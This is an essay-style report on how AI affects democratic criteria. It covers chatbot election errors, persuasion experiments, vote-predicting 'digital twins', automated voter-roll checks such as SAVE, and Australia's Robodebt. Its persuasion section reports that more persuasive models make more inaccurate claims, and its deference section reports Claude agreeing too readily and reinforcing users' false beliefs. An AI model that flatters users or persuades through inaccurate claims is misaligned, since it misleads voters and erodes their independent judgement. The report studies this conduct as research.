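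For the midterms, the Washington Post collected 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Wilkins reports that a guide for Missouri included a Senate seat that was not up for election, and one for Wyoming listed candidates for town offices as candidates for federal ones. Chatbots asked for an address's congressional district gave no district 48 per cent of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22 per cent of the time, so about 11 per cent of all attempts (0.52 × 0.22) gave the wrong district. Wilkins's article presents the 48 per cent as an error rate, but a voter who gets no answer will probably look elsewhere.

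The percentages from these tests cannot be compared, because each organisation chose its own questions and its own definition of failure. The tests all found that errors are common in election details, which are often local and recent. None measured how much voters end up knowing, which also depends on what they would otherwise have read and whether they check the answers. In a poll for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20 per cent of Americans thought it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate.

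### How chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in Science in December 2025) tested 19 language models on adults in the UK, collecting 76,977 responses on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. On average across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive chat.

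Presenting facts was the most effective way to persuade people. Models told to present facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training were 3.5 points apart. A company can therefore make its chatbot considerably more persuasive by retraining it, and users would have no easy way to notice.

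The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Across the study, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. Instructing the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. They also estimated that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

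The false claims themselves do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of true ones and starts making things up. If he is right, a rule that made chatbots accurate would still leave them much of their power to persuade.

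A second study, by Lin and colleagues, appeared in Nature at the same time and tested persuasion during real election campaigns. According to *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and paired each with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chats took about six minutes. On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, Polskie Radio reports. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

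The effects were larger outside the American presidential race. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections, and with 500 in Massachusetts before a vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots moved opponents by ten points or more in many cases. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, although all had instructions to stick to the facts.

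A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means full support for Harris still votes for Trump, so the shifts in points don't measure how many votes changed. The participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them and had agreed to talk to it, whereas in a real campaign people can close the window and will hear from the other side.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models, including some from 2026, with human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to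 a person. When the researchers made a model write replies as short and slow as a person's, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The models seem to persuade more people because they make more claims in the same conversation.

Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. But among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

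As a rough estimate, if 8 per cent of voters each had one such conversation the day before an election, all with models arguing for the same side, the average attitude across the electorate would shift by about one point (0.08 × 12.9). If the conversations happened ten months earlier, the shift would be about 0.15 points. Even the one-point estimate is probably too high for most uses today, because ordinary chatbots usually have no instructions to argue for a side. It would be too low if people talked politics with the same chatbot every week and the effects added up, but no experiment has yet tested this over a whole campaign.

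Scholars disagree about whether this kind of persuasion harms enlightened understanding. The political scientist Ethan Porter told Scientific American that he finds it encouraging that evidence can change people's minds even when it contradicts what they believe. Dahl's criterion is meant to make it possible for voters to learn something relevant and change their minds. The philosopher Adina Roskies replies that people respond to apparent facts whether or not they are accurate. A model can also mislead with true facts if it gives thirty for one side and none for the other. Experiments could settle much of this disagreement by testing whether people can, after the chat, answer factual questions whose answers count against the side they heard.

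Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that the companies supplying these systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access. Suspicion of bias gives people some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when they believed it was politically biased. But suspicion also made people less receptive to good information, since ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe.

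### Whether people end up knowing more

The best evidence for the benefits of chatbots comes from experiments that measure what people know after using them. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute report trials with 2,858 people in total. Some researched political issues by talking to a chatbot and others by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. The result held across models, issues and instructions.

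This is hard to reconcile with error rates of 34 or 36 per cent unless accuracy depends on the kind of question. The trials dealt with general political issues, on which there is plenty of reliable information, while several of the tests for errors asked about particular constituencies and candidates. An answer that contains an error can also still leave a person better informed overall. Someone forming a view on immigration may therefore learn as much from a chatbot as from a search engine, but should still look up her polling station on an official site.

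AI systems can also help citizens learn from one another. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those rankings to pick one. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it. In a study with more than 5,000 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

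An earlier tool, tested in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), had a smaller role in the discussion. One of two people arguing about a divisive political issue received its suggestions for phrasing messages and could accept, change or ignore them. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy, which is reassuring if the aim is to improve discussion without steering opinions.

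Since then, researchers have argued for using such tools much more widely. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members because facilitators, venues and payments are expensive. AI could summarise, translate and moderate discussions among thousands of people at little extra cost per person. They want AI to stay out of formal decisions and to help people reflect without reaching conclusions for them. They acknowledge that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views.

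Their case for doing this on a national scale still rests mostly on argument. The Habermas Machine's results also concern agreement more than understanding. A group may endorse a statement because it is vague, and whoever writes the statement has some of a proposer's power to shape what the group appears to think. An organiser could test for understanding by asking members, before and after they deliberate, to state the best argument against their own position.

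### Deference in real conversations

Experiments show how chatbots can affect people in a study, but not how often these effects occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

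One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above nature, contrary to her own values. If she asks it to write to the authorities for her, the letter might misstate her position. A fact-checker could catch only the false claim about the forest.

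Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Evidence that a person had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent, and evidence that a person had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds appeared in about 5 per cent of conversations about society and culture, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

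The false belief usually began with something the person already thought. Claude agreed too readily, and the person built on its agreement. In politics, a chatbot that did this would be more likely to strengthen a voter's existing opinion than to change it. People also gave the problematic conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations, so a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

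The rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people were affected. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 32 per cent chance of at least one. But a small number of vulnerable people probably account for many of them, and the study can't show how many. It also covered only what people typed, so it missed anyone who acted on bad advice and didn't return to mention it. Another AI model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale over 95 per cent of the time, but it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

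The study gives no rate for political deference, because "society and culture" is a far broader category than voting and Claude's users may not resemble ChatGPT's. Its results suggest that most people don't hand over their judgement entirely, and that a survey of a few thousand voters would find few extreme cases.

### When better-informed voters decide worse

Even if every voter who consults AI becomes better informed, the electorate can make worse decisions. The reason comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the right one, independently of the others. The number of right votes averages 551, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority takes 501 votes, about three standard deviations below the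 average, so the majority is right over 99.9 per cent of the time. Because the voters err independently, their mistakes mostly cancel out.

If all 1,001 voters instead follow one adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, each voter is right much more often than before. But their errors no longer cancel out, because when the adviser is wrong, every voter is wrong. The majority is therefore right only 80 per cent of the time, and the chance of a wrong decision rises from less than one in a thousand to one in five.

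The adviser does not need many followers to have this effect. The table shows what happens when some voters follow an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time and the rest decide independently.

| How the 1,001 voters decide | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All decide independently | 55% | 99.9% |
| 50 follow one adviser | 56% | 99% |
| 100 follow one adviser | 57% | 87% |
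| 200 follow one adviser | 60% | 80% |
| All follow one adviser | 80% | 80% |
| A third each follow three independent advisers | 80% | 90% |
| The same, but the advisers share half their errors | 80% | 87% |

With 200 followers, the adviser already determines the outcome whenever it is wrong. If a share *f* of voters follow its wrong advice, the rest can be expected to outvote them only if 0.55(1 − *f*) is more than 0.5, so *f* must be below about 9 per cent. The 8 per cent of American voters who looked up election information with chatbots is close to that limit, but the figures are not comparable, because those voters used several chatbots, often just to look up facts, and few of them can have voted exactly as a chatbot told them.

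Disagreement among advisers restores some of the protection. If three independent advisers have equal numbers of followers, the majority of voters is wrong only when at least two advisers are wrong, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. With five advisers, this rises to 94 per cent. The followers must be divided fairly evenly. If 60 per cent of voters follow one of the three advisers, the other voters cannot outvote them, and the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Advisers also protect less when they make the same mistakes. In the last row of the table, each adviser is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but half of those errors come from a source that misleads all three at once.

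Some evidence suggests that chatbots share errors. Wilkins reports that the false information in the Washington Post's voter guides usually came from other AI-generated websites, which several chatbots can read. Jiang and colleagues also found that different models tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions. A voter who asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer may therefore learn little. Enríquez and colleagues describe a general habit behind this mistake, correlation neglect, in which people become too confident because they treat sources that repeat one another as independent.

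The example depends on assumptions that real elections do not meet, most importantly that voters were independent before AI arrived. Real voters already shared newspapers, television channels and party loyalties. If the 1,001 voters had instead been split evenly among three independent newspapers, each right 65 per cent of the time, the majority would have been right only 72 per cent of the time. Moving everyone to the single adviser would then have improved the decision.

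Condorcet's result also reverses when voters are right less than half the time. If a widespread misconception leaves each voter with a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority is almost always wrong, and an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time would help greatly. Many political questions have no right answer that all voters share, because people want different things. The example assumes that voters either follow an adviser completely or ignore it. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts and then weighs them herself may become more accurate while her errors remain largely independent of other voters' errors.

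We therefore can't predict from this example whether AI will make elections better or worse. But it shows that measuring the average voter's accuracy is not enough, because an electorate that is well informed on average can still be fragile if its information comes from one source.

### Measuring the loss of independent judgement

An assessor can begin by counting the independent sources voters rely on. A panel of voters records where they learned about an issue, and researchers trace each entry back to the original report, document or data. If voters name ten outlets and chatbots that all draw on two news agencies and one AI-generated website, they have far fewer independent sources than they think. A country could keep hundreds of free newspapers and still lose much of the benefit of Dahl's alternative sources of information if most people read them through one company's summaries. The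 share of voters who rely on the most popular AI system is therefore worth tracking from one election to the next.

Researchers should test separately whether chatbots make the same errors. Suppose they ask two chatbots 500 political questions with known answers, and each gets 100 wrong. If the errors were independent, both chatbots would be wrong on about 20 questions. If both were wrong on 75, asking the second chatbot would offer little protection against the first one's errors. Some overlap is normal because some questions are harder than others, so the researchers should compare it with the overlap between two newspapers or two human experts. They should also check whether the chatbots give the same wrong answer, which is stronger evidence of a common source than two different wrong answers.

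The last sign is that voters may become unable to say why they hold a view. An interviewer can test this by asking people for their main reason for supporting a policy and the best objection to it. Poor answers alone wouldn't show that AI had eroded understanding, since many people voted by habit or party loyalty long before chatbots existed, and Dahl's criterion requires only the opportunity to learn. A voter may also sensibly take a chatbot's advice as she would a doctor's, provided she could check it and seek advice elsewhere. It would be more worrying if people who began using AI for politics lost more of their ability to give reasons than similar people who didn't, or if hundreds of them gave the same reasons in the same order and couldn't answer the first follow-up question.

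## Voting equality and inclusion when the deciding stage moves

Voters control a decision only if their votes settle it, however well they understand the question. Dahl's criterion of voting equality therefore applies to the decisive stage, and buying an AI system can change which stage that is.

Suppose a city elects a council that has promised public housing to those who need it most. Officials buy a system that scores applicants, and its supplier has already set how many points applicants get for living in an overcrowded flat compared with spending a year on the waiting list. If nobody on the council reviews those points, the supplier largely decides who gets a home, even though voters had an equal say in choosing the principle.

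Such choices arise throughout the making of an AI system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists whether to use AI at all, which data to train it on, how to label the data, what the system should optimise, and when it is good enough to deploy. It notes that a small number of people usually make these decisions. Many are harmless technical matters, so an assessor has to find out which ones decide something voters care about.

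One way to test whether the deciding stage has moved is to vary the instructions and the supplier separately. The city could run 1,000 past applications through the system under each main party's housing policy, then do the same with a rival supplier's system. If changing the party's policy alters 300 results and changing the supplier alters 20, the election still decides most of what is at stake. If the figures are reversed, the deciding stage has moved to procurement, unless the parties want the same thing or the two systems differ only on near-ties.

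### The comparison with central banks and agencies

A fair objection is that voters never decided such things anyway. A nine-member committee at the Bank of England sets British interest rates, and its decisions shift money between savers and borrowers on a scale no housing system could match.

British voters still have considerable control over the committee. The elected government sets the inflation target, the members are named and publish their votes and reasons, and Parliament can change the law that gives them the job. Voters have less control over the European Central Bank, because its mandate is set by a treaty that can change only if every member state agrees. Some existing institutions already come close to alienation of control, so an AI system is not a new kind of threat merely because nobody votes on its outputs.

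An AI system should be judged by the conditions that make a central bank acceptable. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate to independent bodies only where they can state a clear goal and the public's preferences are fairly settled. Legislatures should themselves make the big choices about who gains and who loses. The housing score fits these conditions badly, because weighing overcrowding against waiting time is a choice about who gains. Parliament also gave the Bank its task openly, whereas a default setting in a purchased product can determine policy without anyone having decided to delegate it.

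In other respects software is easier to control than a committee. Officials can publish its settings, rerun old cases and change a weight overnight, but they can't do any of this with a central banker's judgement. A system that applies weights the council has debated and voted on does not erode democratic control, even if it decides every case by itself.

### Letting AI predict citizens' votes

Some proposals would deliberately move the deciding stage. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving each citizen a software agent that could vote on laws for them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from Toulouse, studies "digital twins" of this kind. It uses an online experiment in Brazil to examine whether the twins can predict what people think of policy proposals those people have not yet rated, and considers how attackers could manipulate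 the twins.

Predicting people's votes is attractive because nobody has time to study hundreds of bills a year, but a predicted vote counts for less than a real one. Suppose each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, so that the total is the margin of yes over no. If a model predicts a woman's vote correctly with probability *p*, it adds her true vote with probability *p* and the opposite vote with probability 1 − *p*. The expected weight of her vote is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1.

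If a model is 80 per cent accurate for one group and 65 per cent accurate for another, the first group's votes have a weight of 0.6 and the second group's have a weight of 0.3, so the second group's votes count half as much. The table shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would vote yes | 240 | 280 | 520 |
| Accuracy of predictions | 80% | 65% | |
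| Predicted to vote yes, on average | 264 | 224 | 488 |

The proposal would win a real vote with 520 in favour but would be expected to lose the predicted vote with 488. If the model were 80 per cent accurate for both groups, every vote would have a weight of 0.6 and the proposal would still be expected to win. Voting equality thus depends more on equal accuracy across groups than on high accuracy.

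Supporters can reply that real elections already weight groups unequally, because some vote less. Suppose 80 per cent of group A votes and only 40 per cent of group B, so the average member of B has half the influence of the average member of A. If a model with the accuracy in the table fills in the missing votes, average influence becomes 0.92 for A and 0.58 for B, and B's influence relative to A's rises from 50 to 63 per cent. Even quite poor predictions can make influence more equal in this sense.

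The calculation leaves out that a voter who stays home can turn out next time, and one who changes her mind can vote differently the same day. A person whose vote a model predicts may never learn that the prediction was wrong. Letting her check and correct each prediction would help, but people who don't have time to study a bill may not have time to check their predicted vote on it either. Using predicted votes in polls and trial runs raises much less concern, provided a real vote still decides the outcome.

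### How well models reproduce different groups

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) tested whether errors in predicted votes are spread evenly across voters. They gave two language models profiles of 10,912 respondents to American election surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020, including each person's race, gender, age, education and ideology. The models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller and older Llama 3.1, predicted which of the two main presidential candidates each person had voted for.

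For 2020, both models were right about 85 per cent of the time, and their estimates of the overall Democratic vote share were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. But Claude put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 10.8 points too low among people with at most a high-school education. Its estimates for both groups were too low in all three elections, and it exaggerated the gap between men and women about threefold. Both models overstated the Democratic share among Native Americans by more than 13 points, although that comparison rests on only 89 people. Both were within a point for Black voters.

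A model can classify most individuals correctly and still make a large error about the group. If a group splits evenly between two parties, and a model correctly identifies 95 per cent of the Republicans but only 75 per cent of the Democrats, it is right 85 per cent of the time. Yet it puts the Democratic share at 40 per cent instead of 50. The formula 2*p* − 1 holds only if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. When they are not, the group's votes lose weight and the count is also biased towards one party.

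In an extreme case, a model assigns everyone in a group to the same party. If 90 per cent of the group votes for that party, the model is 90 per cent accurate, but no member's opinion affects the prediction. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a person's race, gender or education, it did this for every group.

The usual remedies did not work. Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference, because its answer was the same each time for more than 99 per cent of people. Instructing it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised its error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

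Changing which fields the profile included had a larger effect. Leaving out gender cut Claude's largest gender error by 42 per cent, and leaving out education cut its largest education error by 64 per cent. Leaving out race made the prediction for Black voters worse, moving their predicted Democratic share from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. None of these changes significantly reduced overall accuracy. Whoever chose the fields would therefore have more influence over the predicted result than thousands of voters, and a check of overall accuracy would not reveal that influence.

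Other research is more favourable. Majumdar and colleagues, whose work Qi and colleagues discuss, found that AI-generated choices matched human ones more consistently for a whole group than for individuals, as one would expect if many errors are random and cancel out. The 2026 study does not give accuracy for each group, so readers cannot calculate the groups' voting weights, and it covers only people who voted for a major party. Companies have since released stronger models than the two it tested. These might make smaller errors, but they might also do worse on policy questions that cut across party lines, where knowing a person's ideology helps less.

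Officials could correct the prediction errors if they knew how large the errors were for each group. To find out, they would have to ask a random sample of real people how they would vote, and that survey would answer the question without any predictions.

### Automated checks of voter lists

Inclusion depends in practice on the list of registered voters, and governments have long used software to check it. The two American systems described here match records between databases. They show what can happen when officials act on a computer's output about who may vote, though neither is modern AI.

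Kansas ran the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, which looked for people registered in two states by comparing names and dates of birth. Such matches are often coincidences. Among 1,000 registered men called John Smith born over a span of 55 years, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 20,000 possible dates of birth, so about 25 pairs will share a date of birth by chance.

In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election, and thought the true rate might be lower because of errors in the records. One strategy suggested to states was to cancel the older registration whenever two shared a name and birth date. The researchers found that this could obstruct about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. That figure is an estimate, not a count of people whom states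 turned away.

The second system, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), began in 1987 as a way to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter rolls for free. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, counted 101 election offices in 29 states that had registered to use it for voter lists. According to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the new version had checked more than 65 million voters and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

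In four jurisdictions, 22 per cent of those it flagged were citizens, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited in News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). If that rate held nationally, about 6,300 citizens would have been wrongly flagged, or one in 10,000 of the voters checked.

The errors fall mainly on people born abroad, who often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. If a tenth of voters were naturalised and all the errors fell on them, an overall error rate of one in 10,000 would mean a rate of about one in 1,000 for naturalised voters. Better matching software would not fix this, because even a very capable AI model would be wrong if it relied on an outdated record.

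The effect of a flag depended on where the voter lived. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that Missouri told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote while the state checked the results. St. Louis County's list of flagged voters then shrank from 691 names to 133. The city of St. Louis, on its lawyer's advice, had taken no action against flagged voters.

Texas sent its lists of flagged voters to the counties, and some counties removed people who did not answer a letter asking for proof of citizenship. In Denton County, 12 of 84 flagged voters proved that they were citizens, and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not. The citizenship of the other 58 was unknown, so SAVE's error rate there could be anywhere from 14 to 83 per cent, but the county removed everyone who missed the deadline. In July 2026 the state told counties to reinstate people they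 had removed whose proof of citizenship was in the driver's licence records (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). By September the state had confirmed nearly 600 flagged voters as citizens and referred 117 people for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*).

Brian Broderick, who leads the federal division that runs SAVE, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that SAVE cannot always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad, and that states decide what to do with the results. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, defended the system, saying, "No system is 100% accurate." When the reporters asked whether it was a problem to bar voters before checking, he called that a "good point". A spokeswoman for the Texas secretary of state said the office had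 not reviewed the results before sending them to counties because it is not an investigative agency. The federal agency left the check to the states and Texas left it to its counties, and some voters lost their registration without anyone establishing that they were ineligible.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that the federal agency's own accuracy figure was 98 per cent for 2025, down from 99 per cent the year before, and that the agency lowered its target from 99 to 97 per cent. The accuracy figure measures how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, so it is compatible with a 22 per cent error rate among the people the automated check flags.

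SAVE can also be useful. Utah's staff used driver's licence data to confirm the citizenship of most of the state's two million voters, and SAVE then cut the unresolved cases from 71,314 to 8,836. FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that staff reviewed those by hand and could not immediately confirm 486. By January they had identified only one noncitizen, and Friedman and Orey report that a second audit in April found 27, with another 25 likely. Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that the Bipartisan Policy Center similarly judged that SAVE performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but has value as a first screen.

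A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 for violating privacy law, and the Supreme Court let it resume in September. The majority said the block hindered lawful checks on individual voters before the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had ignored the danger to recently naturalised citizens. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, expects little effect on how elections run and perhaps a small improvement in the voter rolls. That may be right overall, but nobody seems to have counted how many eligible citizens missed a vote because the system wrongly flagged them.

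Before acting on any flag, a state could measure the risk by running 1,000 people who became citizens in the past two years through the system and counting how many it flags. The result would show how much checking each flag needs. Even a flag that is often wrong does not threaten inclusion if it only prompts staff to look at a voter's file, but one that leads to removal unless the voter replies does, because it makes citizens prove again that they belong to the electorate. Dahl's wording suggests that long-term residents without citizenship should have the vote too, but that is a separate question for legislators.

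### Whose values a supplier's model applies

Wrongly flagging a citizen excludes them from the deciding body, while buying a model may give an outsider a part in its decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges because both apply general rules to cases that no legislature foresaw. When the rules and past cases allow more than one answer, the choice has to rest on values, and Caputo asks whose values those should be. A country's judges hold office under laws its citizens can change, and higher courts can reverse their rulings. Neither check applies to a supplier's staff when they train a model to prefer some answers over others.

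A software supplier becomes a decision-maker when its choices settle something that the law left open and nobody in government reviews them. Suppose a benefits law allows payments for "exceptional hardship", and a model recommends who qualifies. If an update makes the model stricter and officials keep accepting its recommendations, the policy changes without any citizen, legislator or minister choosing the change. Most purchases do not give the supplier this power. A ministry that writes its letters with foreign software, for example, still decides what the letters say.

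A ministry can detect when a new version of an AI system changes its recommendations by keeping 1,000 closed cases and running them through each version before it goes live. If 40 recommendations change while the law and the instructions stay the same, someone accountable should review those 40 and decide whether to accept the update. The contract has to let the ministry stay on the old version during the review.

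A supplier's nationality matters less than this kind of control. Voters elect neither domestic nor foreign companies, though a legislature can more easily regulate a domestic one, and a foreign government may be able to put pressure on its own firms. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids unwanted updates but still inherits the values from the model's training. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a domestic supplier's principles can limit what an elected government does. A private company set those limits on surveillance, even if some people welcome them. The government could still go to another supplier, and it did.

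A company whose model is used by many governments could ask a fair global assembly what values the model should have, but the citizens of any one country would be a small minority in that assembly. This would make the company's decisions more democratic, but a country whose ministries relied on the model would still be following rules chosen mostly by people in other countries.

### Social choice and collective control

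Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, provides tests of whether an AI system responds to the people it affects. Bachmann and colleagues treat the system as a function *f* that takes a request *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of *n* people or groups, and returns an outcome *Y* = *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ). They then ask whether the function has the properties that theorists require of a voting rule.

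Anonymity, the requirement to treat all participants alike, is too weak because a system that ignores everybody satisfies it. *f*(*X*) gives each person the same influence, namely none, which is a formal version of the decisive-stage problem. A second property, participation, requires that nobody get a worse outcome by stating a preference than by staying silent. Unanimity requires that the system never choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one. AI systems are too complex for proofs of such properties, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations across many test cases. For instance, an assessor could compare the system's answers with and without public input and count how often the input led to an answer that everyone liked less.

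The theory also helps when people must agree on a setting. Suppose five groups propose a maximum error rate for a benefits system of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent. The average is 6.2 and the median is 3. If the last group exaggerates and proposes 50, the average rises to 12.2 but the median stays the same. Using the median removes much of the reward for exaggerating.

These methods leave the hardest political questions open. Someone must decide which groups take part and how much weight each receives, and Bachmann and colleagues say that people should decide this democratically too. Few participants can rank thousands of possible outputs, so another AI model may have to infer their preferences from a short statement, which brings back the problem of unequal accuracy. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list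 of reasonable conditions in every case. In the model, the company that controls the system is not one of the participants, but it ultimately decides the form of *f*.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, classify how much decision-making power an organisation has given up, from level 0, where it decides alone, to level 5, where the public also controls how and when decisions are made. At level 1, a public process advises the organisation. At level 2, the public decision takes effect unless the organisation uses a set procedure to amend or veto it, and from level 3 the decision is binding. In one trial, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. It trained a research model on the results and used one of the principles for a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues class this as informing the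 company's decision. Participants may have had equal votes, but the company decided how to use the results.

They also warn against making a process binding before it is good enough, since a poorly informed or unrepresentative group could then impose a bad decision. A government has a more familiar option. The council in the housing example could debate how many points overcrowding should earn, vote on the number, and forbid the supplier to change it without another vote. That would return the choice to people voters can remove, but it works only for values that someone can write as a setting.

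## Whether wrong administrative decisions still get corrected

A council can vote on how many points a housing applicant gets for living in an overcrowded flat, and its software can still count them wrongly. Every government makes wrong decisions, with or without computers, so errors alone don't show that citizens have lost control. Citizens keep control if errors are discovered, someone is held responsible, and officials then change what they do. Complaints have to be passed up the chain of delegation to someone who can change the rule.

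All five criteria depend on wrong administrative decisions being corrected. If a legislature passes one rule and an agency's software applies another, citizens' equal votes have not decided the outcome. Voters cannot judge a government by errors they never hear about, or put those errors on the agenda. A claimant whose objection gets no answer has no say in the decision that affects her most. If the errors fall mainly on one group, its members are subject to the laws without being equally protected by them.

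Inquiries and courts have examined four automated systems closely enough to show how correction works in practice. All four looked for welfare fraud or overpayments.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't explain, the department recorded a debt and could take the money from their benefits, tax refund or bank account.

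Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. She is left with a debt of A$2,600, although she reported everything correctly. An expert who wrote a report for the later royal commission explains in The Conversation that the method in effect treated earnings as stable all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time hours.

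The law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had pointed this out in 2014, and in February 2015 a memo told the responsible ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Cabinet expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

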